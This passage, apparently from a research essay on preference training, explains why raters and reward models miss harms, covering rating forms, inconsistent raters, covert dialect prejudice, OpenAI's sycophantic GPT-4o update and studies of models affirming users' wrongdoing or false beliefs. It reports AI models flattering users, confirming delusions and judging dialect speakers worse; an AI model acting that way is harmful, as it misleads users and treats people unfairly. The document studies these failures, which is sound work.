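A penalty may also spread less well to harms that people seldom write about. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a small controlled experiment on the spread of misbehaviour rather than penalties. The researchers trained models on artificial tasks, each with an acceptable and a misaligned version, then briefly trained them on the misaligned version in one domain. For a harder task, the misbehaviour spread to other domains more readily if the models had seen more of the misaligned version early in training. The ratio of misbehaviour in other domains to misbehaviour in the trained domain rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37. For an easy task, early exposure made little difference. If penalties behave similarly, a reward model will extend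 them most reliably to harms that its original training data covered well.

The reply therefore works best for a harm that many people have described, that resembles harms raters already mark down, and that rarely appears in the comparisons. An answer that helps someone isolate an elderly relative from her friends might qualify, since people have written plenty about controlling behaviour and most raters would object to cruder versions of it. Gradual dependence on a model for every message to one's family is a poor candidate because it is too new for people to have written much about it, it resembles ordinary help, and raters reward it whenever they choose the more complete script. A developer who has reason to think that raters misjudge a particular harm may do better to leave out comparisons involving that harm than to collect thousands more.

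## What raters overlook and rating forms leave out

The worked examples in the last section assumed that a choice between two answers shows what the rater thinks of them. Real raters use forms that cover only some things, and they sometimes contradict themselves or have no opinion. These problems can also leave a harm uncorrected, and they are easy to mistake for a missing concept. Preference training has done little to remove prejudice against dialects from the models researchers have tested. That makes the prejudice look like a better example of a missing concept, but there is also a strong rival explanation for why it persists.

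### What people wrote in the comment box

Wang and colleagues let their 637 raters write comments about anything the form left out. Each rater judged about 50 of 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts designed to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. They ticked categories such as violence, and scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful others would find it. They left 5,372 comments, on about one judgment in six, and a third of the raters wrote none.

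Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times, but the form had no category for frightening someone. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images, and the next largest group concerned images that raters had judged not harmful. One rater wrote about an image of red paint, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood."

Other comments were about badly drawn faces and bodies. Developers usually treat these as a quality problem, separate from safety, and the instructions did not mention image quality. But one rater took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain", so the drawing error made the image seem to show somebody suffering. Another rater, looking at a different image, thought the man just had a slightly distorted face and saw no harm in it.

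Raters also judged the prompt, though the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes." A developer deciding whether the generator should have refused the request would want to know this, but a score for the image alone does not record it.

Raters also tended to focus on nudity and overlook a stereotype or violence in the same image. Wang and colleagues suggest that nudity is easier to flag because it is either present or not, while a stereotype is a matter of degree. A rater who flags only the nudity may still understand stereotypes well.

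Wang and colleagues also conclude, from indirect evidence, that the guidelines influenced both which images raters flagged and the moral reasons they gave. The instructions encouraged raters to be neutral and objective, and a classifier built on GPT-4o found no moral language in them. The same classifier found moral language in 7.0% of the prompts and 24.4% of the comments, so raters were raising considerations nobody had asked for. Comments about care, equality or purity (roughly, whether something is disgusting or degrading) were associated with higher harm scores. However, the classifier is not very good. On a test set of Reddit posts, trained human annotators agreed with only 31% of its "purity" labels. The study also gave all raters the same instructions, so we cannot tell how many more harms they would have flagged on a better form.

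In most of these comments, a rater noticed something that the form had no category for. People who write that a picture frightened them, or that a prompt was racist, can identify what bothered them. The form was only partly at fault, because it included a general harm score that a frightened rater could have raised without finding a category. In those cases the developer still learns that the rater objected, but not why.

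The comments that come closest to revealing a missing concept are the ones mentioned earlier that amount to little more than "weird". But a comment box only collects reactions, so a harm that produced no reaction would not appear in any of the 5,372 comments.

The scores give some indication of who reacts most. Raters generally thought an image more harmful to other people than to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, this gap was smaller for women (0.22 points) than for men (0.36), and smaller for Black raters (0.14) than for White raters (0.34), mainly because women and Black raters reported more harm to themselves. The difference between men and women hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed the 350 sexual or gender-related images, and a similar check for race gave the same result. This suggests that raters were not just reacting to pictures of people like them. Experience of one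 kind of harm may make people more alert to harm in general, which is one reason to recruit people with such experience even when the developer does not know what they will find.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Comments help only if they report the rater's real reasons, and they may not. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers, twenty times each. After some of the choices, a page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to explain why. On four of the twenty trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants objected to only 9% of these 200 swaps.

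One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer instead, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness", and first demonstrated it in 2005 by swapping photographs of faces.

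The experiment suggests that many choices between AI answers are weakly held, and that people can improvise a reason for a choice they did not make. A developer who reads raters' explanations to learn what they care about should bear this in mind. The 91% does not measure the share of training labels that are wrong, because Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, and ordinary rating websites do not swap anything. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing. About 40% showed some awareness of them, and nine people who had not objected at the time described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

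Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some ratings express no preference at all. They searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In one dataset, they found 44 cases where a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these the rater had no real preference, since a greeting offers little to have a preference about. In another 14, the rater seemed to have made up a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

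The other dataset contains a more alarming example, in which a rater gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language.

These problems are serious for preference training, but they do not show that raters lack concepts. The rater who scored the two reactor requests plainly has the concept of a dangerous request, because she applied it to one of them. Someone who lacks the concept of a harm would probably be consistent, giving the harmful answer the same good rating on Monday and on Friday and passing any test of reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that consistency checks cannot detect a rater who always understands "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend.

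The two problems also have different effects on a reward model. In the birthday example, where one rater in ten recognised the harm, the harmful reply won 54.6% of comparisons and received a learned reward of +0.18. If the raters also pressed the wrong button at random in one comparison out of five, the harmful reply would win 52.8% and its reward would fall to +0.11. Random mistakes shrink the difference between two answers without reversing it. With enough ratings, the developer can still tell which answer raters prefer, but more ratings cannot make up for a harm that most raters overlook.

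Real inconsistency is not completely random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters in the second dataset gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and that leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inattentive raters may miss harms more often than they imagine them. Part of the difference in scores could also be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

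Wu shows why a developer might not notice any of this. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, and halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong, or about 33% for a larger model.

### Telling raters about a dialect

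Many Black Americans speak African American English, which researchers also call African American Language or African American Vernacular English. The dialect has its own grammar. In "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", for instance, "be" means that the speaker regularly feels this way. People who do not speak the dialect often hear it as careless or rude.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that raters in several widely used collections of tweets were more likely to have marked a tweet as toxic if it had features of African American English. Models trained on those labels showed the same bias. They were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American.

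The study then tried to change the ratings. *The risk of bias in hate speech detection*, a later summary, describes three groups of raters. One group received no extra information, one was alerted to the tweet's dialect, and one was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. All raters said whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. Raters alerted to the dialect were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive, and thinking about the author's race had a similar effect.

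This is early evidence that a sentence of context can change what raters mark down, as we would expect if they had been missing something. But it is not clear what they had been missing. The message may have given them a new idea, such as that a word can be an insult in one community and friendly in another. Or they may have already had that idea and only needed to learn that it applied to this tweet. It is also possible that mentioning race made them afraid of looking racist.

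The first two possibilities would make the ratings more accurate, while the third would only make them more lenient. One way to tell which happened would be to check whether the better-informed raters moved closer to the judgments of people who speak the dialect. Wang and colleagues report a case that suggests how far apart groups of raters can be. When a prompt used the n-word, every Black rater labelled the resulting image safe and every other rater labelled it unsafe. This is only one image, but carelessness is unlikely to explain the split.

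Raters let through most of the harms in earlier sections, but Sap's raters condemned harmless tweets. The harm fell on the people who wrote them, whose posts a moderation system might then remove. Nothing in the tweet could have alerted a rater to that harm, because the rating caused it.

### Matched-guise probing

A model can be prejudiced against a dialect without ever producing a sentence that anyone would object to. To detect this, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted an old technique from linguistics. In the original version, listeners hear recordings in two dialects or languages and say what they think of the speakers. The version for language models, called matched-guise probing, has four steps:

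1. Take a set of texts in African American English and translate each into Standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets.
2. Put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says ... tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
4. Compare the probabilities for the two versions, then average over all the tweets and over several wordings of the sentence.

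For a single wording, the score for a word $w$ is

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(w \mid a_i)}{P(w \mid s_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tweets, $a_i$ is the unfinished sentence containing the dialect version of tweet $i$, and $s_i$ is the same sentence containing the standard version. A positive score means the model associates the word more with the dialect, even though the prompt never mentions race. If "lazy" always had a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, its score would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

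Hofmann and colleagues also used tweets that were not translations of each other. This method is more realistic, since people who speak differently often write about different things, but it makes the cause of any difference less certain. The two methods gave similar results overall, and the figures below combine them.

The study covered twelve versions of five models, of which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the newest. It took its adjectives from a series of experiments, begun in 1933, in which American students picked the words they thought best described various ethnic groups. The adjectives that the models linked to African American English resembled the students' choices from the 1930s more than those from any later decade, and on average they were even less favourable than the 1930s choices. Yet when the prompt explicitly named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives,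 such as "brilliant". Tests with Appalachian English and with texts containing random errors suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. When asked to match speakers to occupations, the models linked African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and Standard American English with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In a hypothetical trial for an unspecified crime, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

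A court would not try someone based on a tweet alone, so these percentages do not estimate what a model would do with a real case file. A difference of five or six points might shrink with more evidence. But a model has no good reason to treat the two defendants differently at all, and companies already use AI to screen job applicants.

The most important result for preference training comes from comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues scored the adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). For prompts that named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. For prompts that only used the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. The gap between the models' open statements and their associations with the dialect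 therefore widened, but only because the open statements became more favourable. This comparison provides no good evidence that feedback made the covert prejudice worse.

### Testing the effect of preference training directly

Two commercial models can differ in many ways besides human feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by doing the training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, in three ways on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and ran matched-guise probing before and after training.

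None of the three methods changed the covert associations much. Neither did training for three times as long, using other preference datasets or starting from a different model. The models' associations with openly named racial groups were easier to change. These results support the earlier finding about GPT-3.5 and make it less likely that an unrelated difference between OpenAI's models explains that finding.

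The prejudice looked different, however. Llama 3 linked African American English with both very favourable and very unfavourable adjectives, and Standard American English with neutral ones, which is strange but not simply hostile. The results for jobs were closer to the earlier ones. When the texts were not translations of each other, almost every model linked African American English with less prestigious occupations.

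Barnhart and colleagues had the resources to adjust only a small set of added weights, which may partly explain why the associations were hard to change. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more training, came closer to treating all adjectives alike, but it linked most of them, good and bad, to Standard American English. Heavier training can therefore change the associations, but here it seems to have replaced one bias with another.

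Reward models may have a similar problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on questions where people had already established which of two answers was better. They then used a program to convert the questions and answers into African American English and tested the reward models again. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. For the question "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one reward model preferred the answer "1234" to a refusal, though it had chosen correctly when the question was in standard English.

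All 17 reward models also scored standard answers higher than the converted versions, but the conversion was sometimes poor, which weakens this evidence. One correct answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which many speakers of African American English would mark down too. When Mire and colleagues used texts written by people, six reward models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the dialect versions higher and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts with no question attached, so they are not a fair test of how reward models score answers either. It seems safest to conclude that the reward models performed worse on the converted text, and to leave open whether they generally score the dialect lower.

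When a user's message was in the dialect, the reward models also gave higher scores to replies in standard English than to replies in the dialect. Favoring standard English could amount to telling these users that their way of speaking does not belong in the conversation. But in another study that Mire and colleagues mention, speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Researchers cannot settle alone whether a reply in standard English harms these speakers, who are much better placed to judge than the raters or the developer.

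### What newer tests show

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets but asked models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models were shown either one tweet at a time or both versions together. The three main models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model of the GPT-4 generation. All three had been trained to be helpful and harmless.

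The models rated Standard American English more favourably even when they saw the tweets separately, though the difference was small or moderate for most traits. One of the largest differences was in how articulate they rated the tweets, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The differences generally grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average increase was about 52%, and eleven of the twelve traits now showed a large difference. Some other versions of Llama did not show the same increase.

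This matters because many decisions are comparisons. An employer who asks a model to rank two applicants may get a more prejudiced result than one who asks for a separate score for each. It could also matter for preference training, since models used in place of human raters often compare two answers side by side. Kondapally and colleagues did not test models used this way.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the differences larger for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model in side-by-side comparisons. Sap's human raters became more lenient when they knew the dialect, so the same information seems to push people and some models in opposite directions. The result also complicates the earlier picture, in which models are prejudiced only when race goes unmentioned. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to be careful about the words "African American" but not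 about the name of a dialect.

There is little evidence about current models. The three models in this 2026 study were already old or small when it appeared, and none of the studies described here tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may do better, but we cannot assume so just because they are more capable. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against people who used it. Someone with access to a current model could repeat the basic test with little effort.

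### Whether raters ever saw the prejudice

Two explanations fit the pattern in GPT-3.5 well. Raters may have recognized open racism and marked it down, but let prejudice against a dialect pass because they lacked the concept. Or they may have understood dialect prejudice perfectly but never encountered it, because ordinary preference data may not have included examples of it.

Suppose a man who writes in African American English sends a model a few of his messages and asks what work might suit him. The model produces two answers, one suggesting he become a cook and the other a security guard, and a rater picks the more helpful one. Neither suggestion is insulting, and the rater can't know that the model would have suggested a degree in economics if the same messages had been in standard English. Seeing the prejudice requires comparing the two conversations, and the rater sees only one. Both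 answers in that conversation are equally affected, so the rater's choice between them doesn't reflect the harm.

Raters may seldom see African American English. Mire and colleagues ran a classifier over the public data used to train 13 of the reward models they studied. The data averaged between 0.05 and 0.08 on a measure of how closely a text resembles the dialect, while real examples of it average 0.39. Hofmann and colleagues similarly point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standard American English equally.

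This explanation is consistent with an experiment by Barnhart and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 translate almost 75,000 preference examples into African American English. Training on the translated examples left the basic pattern of covert associations in place. The translation added the dialect but no prejudice for a rater to reject, and the better answer in each pair was still better for the same reasons, such as being safer or more useful. The experiment therefore shows that exposure to the dialect is not enough to remove the associations, but this explanation does not assume that it is.

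Kondapally and colleagues came closer to supplying the right kind of example by training Llama 3.1 8B to give the dialect versions of tweets the same scores it had given the standard versions. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the difference shrank for about half the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, it shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The study used a small model, a small dataset and no human raters, but it suggests that a model can keep much of a prejudice even after training on examples that directly contradict it. Part of the problem may be that associations from the original training text are hard to remove.

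A lack of examples cannot fully explain the problem either, because Sap's raters did see the dialect. They read tweets in African American English and marked too many of them as offensive, and models learned to do the same. More examples help only if raters understand what they are judging. If a developer had collected thousands more and sent them to raters like these, the reward model would have learned their prejudice more thoroughly.

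The people who designed the datasets and tests may also have lacked the concept of dialect prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people in AI, like people in general, know much more about open racism than about covert racism, and that this is why developers built filters and tests only for the open kind. Outside AI, linguists had already shown that landlords turn callers away because of how they sound, and Black Americans who had made those calls knew it from experience. But if nobody designing a dataset thinks of dialect, nobody will put the same question to a model in two dialects, and raters will never have the chance to object.

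The experiment proposed earlier, in which only some raters learn the concept, could distinguish between these explanations. Every rater would see the job suggestions a model gave for both versions of the same messages. If the uninformed raters object too, then raters had lacked the examples. This result seems most likely, since people don't need a special concept to see that two people who said the same thing should get the same advice. If even the informed raters see nothing wrong, they may share the prejudice.

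## Harmful answers that users rate highly

Raters may never have had the chance to object to dialect prejudice, because it doesn't show in a single conversation. Their failure to correct flattery is harder to explain that way, because the person being flattered reads the answer and often gives it a thumbs-up. OpenAI had to withdraw an update in April 2025 because of this problem, and researchers have since studied it in experiments and in real conversations.

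### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

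The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of people's feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

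Giving the thumbs signal more weight can make training encourage flattery, even if each signal scores flattery exactly as before. Suppose the main signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal adds 0.8. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, flattery lowers the answer's reward by 0.24 points. If it makes up 40%, flattery raises the reward by 0.02. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

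OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. The model generally did well on its automated behaviour tests, but none measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that staff called this version HH and that, according to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

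The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs signal because it also counted thumbs ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whatever else about the model has changed.

The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model to see how it feels to use. Some testers felt that something was off, while others were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the model anyway and later said that this was the wrong decision.

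OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy before this failure. The Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company also had research under way on emotional reliance. But it had no measurement of sycophancy that could have stopped the launch, and it has since begun adding one.

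The testers' case most closely matches the fourth of the five reasons a harm can escape a rating, in which a rater notices something but the form has no place for it. The testers did notice something, but the launch process gave their impressions much less weight than the numbers. The match is imperfect because they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, although they knew the word and their company had a rule against it. In this they resemble the surgeons who understood pain but did not apply the concept to newborns.

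It is less clear why the users in the A/B test liked the update. OpenAI says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests the third reason, that the harm appears only later or across many answers. For example, a user might enjoy the first compliment and realize only after dozens more that the model would praise anything.

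However, within three days of the full launch, a large public and OpenAI's own staff had recognised a problem that the ratings from a small test had missed. Perhaps it helped that people could compare the responses they got. If ChatGPT tells you that your business plan is brilliant, you may believe it, but you will probably stop believing it once you learn that all your friends were told the same thing. OpenAI says that it was watching both user feedback and internal signals that weekend, and it thanked people for speaking up, but it does not say who noticed what.

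### Advice about quarrels

The best evidence on how sycophancy affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

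Cheng and colleagues first measured how common this was in 11 models. They counted the replies that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, then divided by the number that explicitly approved or disapproved. On 3,027 requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which apparently means 48 percentage points.

They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one case described by The Decoder, the writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate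 that the park had no bins.

A third test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models approved of 47%. This figure and the one for advice leave out neutral replies, which were common. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice took a clear side. The figures are also limited to models tested from March to August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to an October 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next but has not disappeared.

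Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested what such replies do to people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much the approving replies changed people's ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the disapproving ones.

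| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

People who got the approving reply felt 25% to 62% more in the right, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

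Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the approving AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

We can use the published margins of error to estimate roughly what this could mean for preference training. If we picked one quality rating at random from each group in the live chat, the approving AI's rating would be higher about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. This is close to the 59.9% assumed in the birthday example for raters who felt only the appeal of the verdict on the sister. No participant compared the two AIs, so this is not a true win rate, but it suggests that the example was realistic about how much people like being told they are right.

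Changing the tone of the replies did not affect people's judgments or their willingness to repair the relationship. Neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI. They trusted it less and rated it lower than a reply they thought a person had written, but it influenced them just as much. So a developer cannot solve the problem by making a model sound colder or by labeling its replies as AI-generated.

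### Flattery compared with blame

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. According to the preprint, the sycophantic AI in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other AI had instructions to treat them as the opposite. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these real conflicts. An AI that condemns everyone will sometimes condemn people who did nothing wrong, and some of those people presumably gave it a low rating because its judgment was wrong.

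The same doubt applies to the change in people's willingness to apologise. Flattery may have made one group less willing, or blame may have made the other group more willing than they should have been. Cheng and colleagues explain that replies meant to be neutral were hard to use because people often took them as approval.

This objection applies less to the imagined disputes, since many readers had already judged the writer to be in the wrong, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's verdicts may reflect the norms of one community. As for the quality ratings, the earlier experiment in which 54.6% of people chose to continue with a sycophantic AI did offer a neutral alternative, so people's preference for approval is probably more than a dislike of blame.

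Participants in these experiments often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, such descriptions were about as common for the sycophantic AI as for the other one. People who knew they were being flattered and enjoyed it would be unlikely to call the AI objective. This is evidence that the fifth reason, that raters see the harm and don't mind, is not a complete explanation.

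The second reason, missing information, seems to fit better than a missing concept, since almost every adult knows what flattery is. The participants saw only one side of the AI's behaviour. As with dialect prejudice, they would have needed to see a second conversation, in this case what the AI told the other person in the quarrel. The sycophantic replies also mentioned that person's point of view less often, so participants had little reason to wonder about it.

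The third reason probably matters too, because a friendship that ends for lack of an apology ends well after the rating. The experiments measured people's intentions right after they read the reply, so we do not know how many quarrels went unrepaired. Some of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who does not rate the reply.

In the live chat, the researchers could have separated some of these reasons with little extra work. According to the preprint, they told participants at the end whether their AI had been set up to agree with them. They could then have asked for the quality ratings again. Lower ratings would probably have meant that people had missed the flattery, while unchanged ratings would have meant that they either did not mind it or believed they deserved it.

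### Three ways a conversation can disempower someone

Experiments cannot show how often such things happen in ordinary use, but Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 gives some idea. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the potential for each kind of distortion as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

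The table applies their three categories to the birthday text and gives the rates that Anthropic published.

| Potential for | What could happen | In the birthday example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something inaccurate | The model states as a fact that the sister forgot on purpose | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The model's view of what is right or good replaces the user's own | The model rules that the sister does not deserve forgiveness | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
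| Action distortion | The user hands over an action that ought to express her own values | The model writes the message and tells her to send it tonight | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

One request for a birthday text would probably count as mild. In the severe cases, users asked the model what to do at every step, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges, or built up elaborate theories of persecution that the model kept confirming. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

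These rates are approximate. On a test set of 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a human judge 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is enough to show that severe cases are rare and mild ones fairly common, but not to distinguish 1 in 210 from 1 in 245.

### A thumbs-up for a false belief

To find out how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. Ratings are voluntary, so this sample probably overrepresents very good and very bad conversations.

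The above-average ratings mentioned earlier come from this sample and held for all three kinds of potential. In the sample's few conversations where something seemed to have actually gone wrong, ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when their actions or value judgments seemed distorted.

The result for false beliefs is the more revealing of the two. In the December sample, people who had come to hold false beliefs said things like "you've opened my eyes". Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of what they now believed. Most expressed no regret. Suppose a man becomes convinced, with the model's encouragement, that his neighbours are spying on him. He will think the conversation helped him discover something important and give it a thumbs-up, just as he would if his neighbours really were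 spying on him.

This is an unusual case of missing information because the harm itself keeps the user from noticing it. Teaching him what a false belief is would not help, because he already knows and thinks this belief is true. A stranger reading the conversation might see the problem at once. Carmita Wood's situation was the reverse, since she knew the harm first-hand and onlookers did not. People are often the best judges of harms they have suffered, but not when the harm consists in being misled.

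The low ratings for distorted actions are less informative because signs of regret helped identify these cases. The contrast with false beliefs is therefore partly a result of how the categories are defined.

The result for distorted value judgments deserves even less weight. Sharma and colleagues found no genuine examples when they checked their classifier, and they detected none in the 1.5 million conversations from December. The classifier flagged some of the rated conversations, but nobody has shown that those flags were correct.

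Still, the cases of regret fit the third of the five reasons. Users who wrote "it wasn't me" were able to recognise what was wrong, but they did so after they had sent the model's message and seen what happened. A rating collected when the model produced the draft would have come too early. The study does not follow people over time, however, so we cannot tell whether those who regretted a message had been pleased with the draft.

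A general rise in ratings over the period could also explain why users gave higher ratings to conversations that had only the potential to disempower. Users gave a thumbs-up to 75.7% of the sampled conversations in October 2024 and 83.7% a year later. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common, so more of them came from the months when ratings were higher overall. This could produce a gap of up to about four percentage points even if users did not care about disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues found the higher ratings in every subject area, which rules out some other explanations, but ruling out this one would require comparing conversations within each month.

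### What a preference model does with such answers

Thumbs ratings affect a model only if developers use them in training, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model). It was as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers used 360 artificial conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw out disempowering answers. Each ended with a message such as a request to be told what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each one, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which answers supported disempowerment. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. Increasing N imitates stronger training.

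For example, suppose 30% of the answers to a message are disempowering and N is 4. A preference model that always scored disempowering answers highest would choose one unless all four were harmless, which is 76% of the time. A model that always scored them lowest would choose one less than 1% of the time, and a model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would choose one 30% of the time. The real preference model behaved much like the last of these. Choosing from more answers did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or substantially increase it.

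This has at least two possible explanations. The people and models whose judgments shaped the preference model may have ignored disempowerment, or some may have disliked it while others liked it, so the effects cancelled out. The birthday example included such a case, where the learned reward was almost exactly zero when the verdict's appeal was worth 0.2 points.

The preference model may also have had a leaning that the test was too noisy to show. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes classified similar answers differently for no apparent reason. In other cases, it treated two answers with identical advice as different because one added something like "but you know best".

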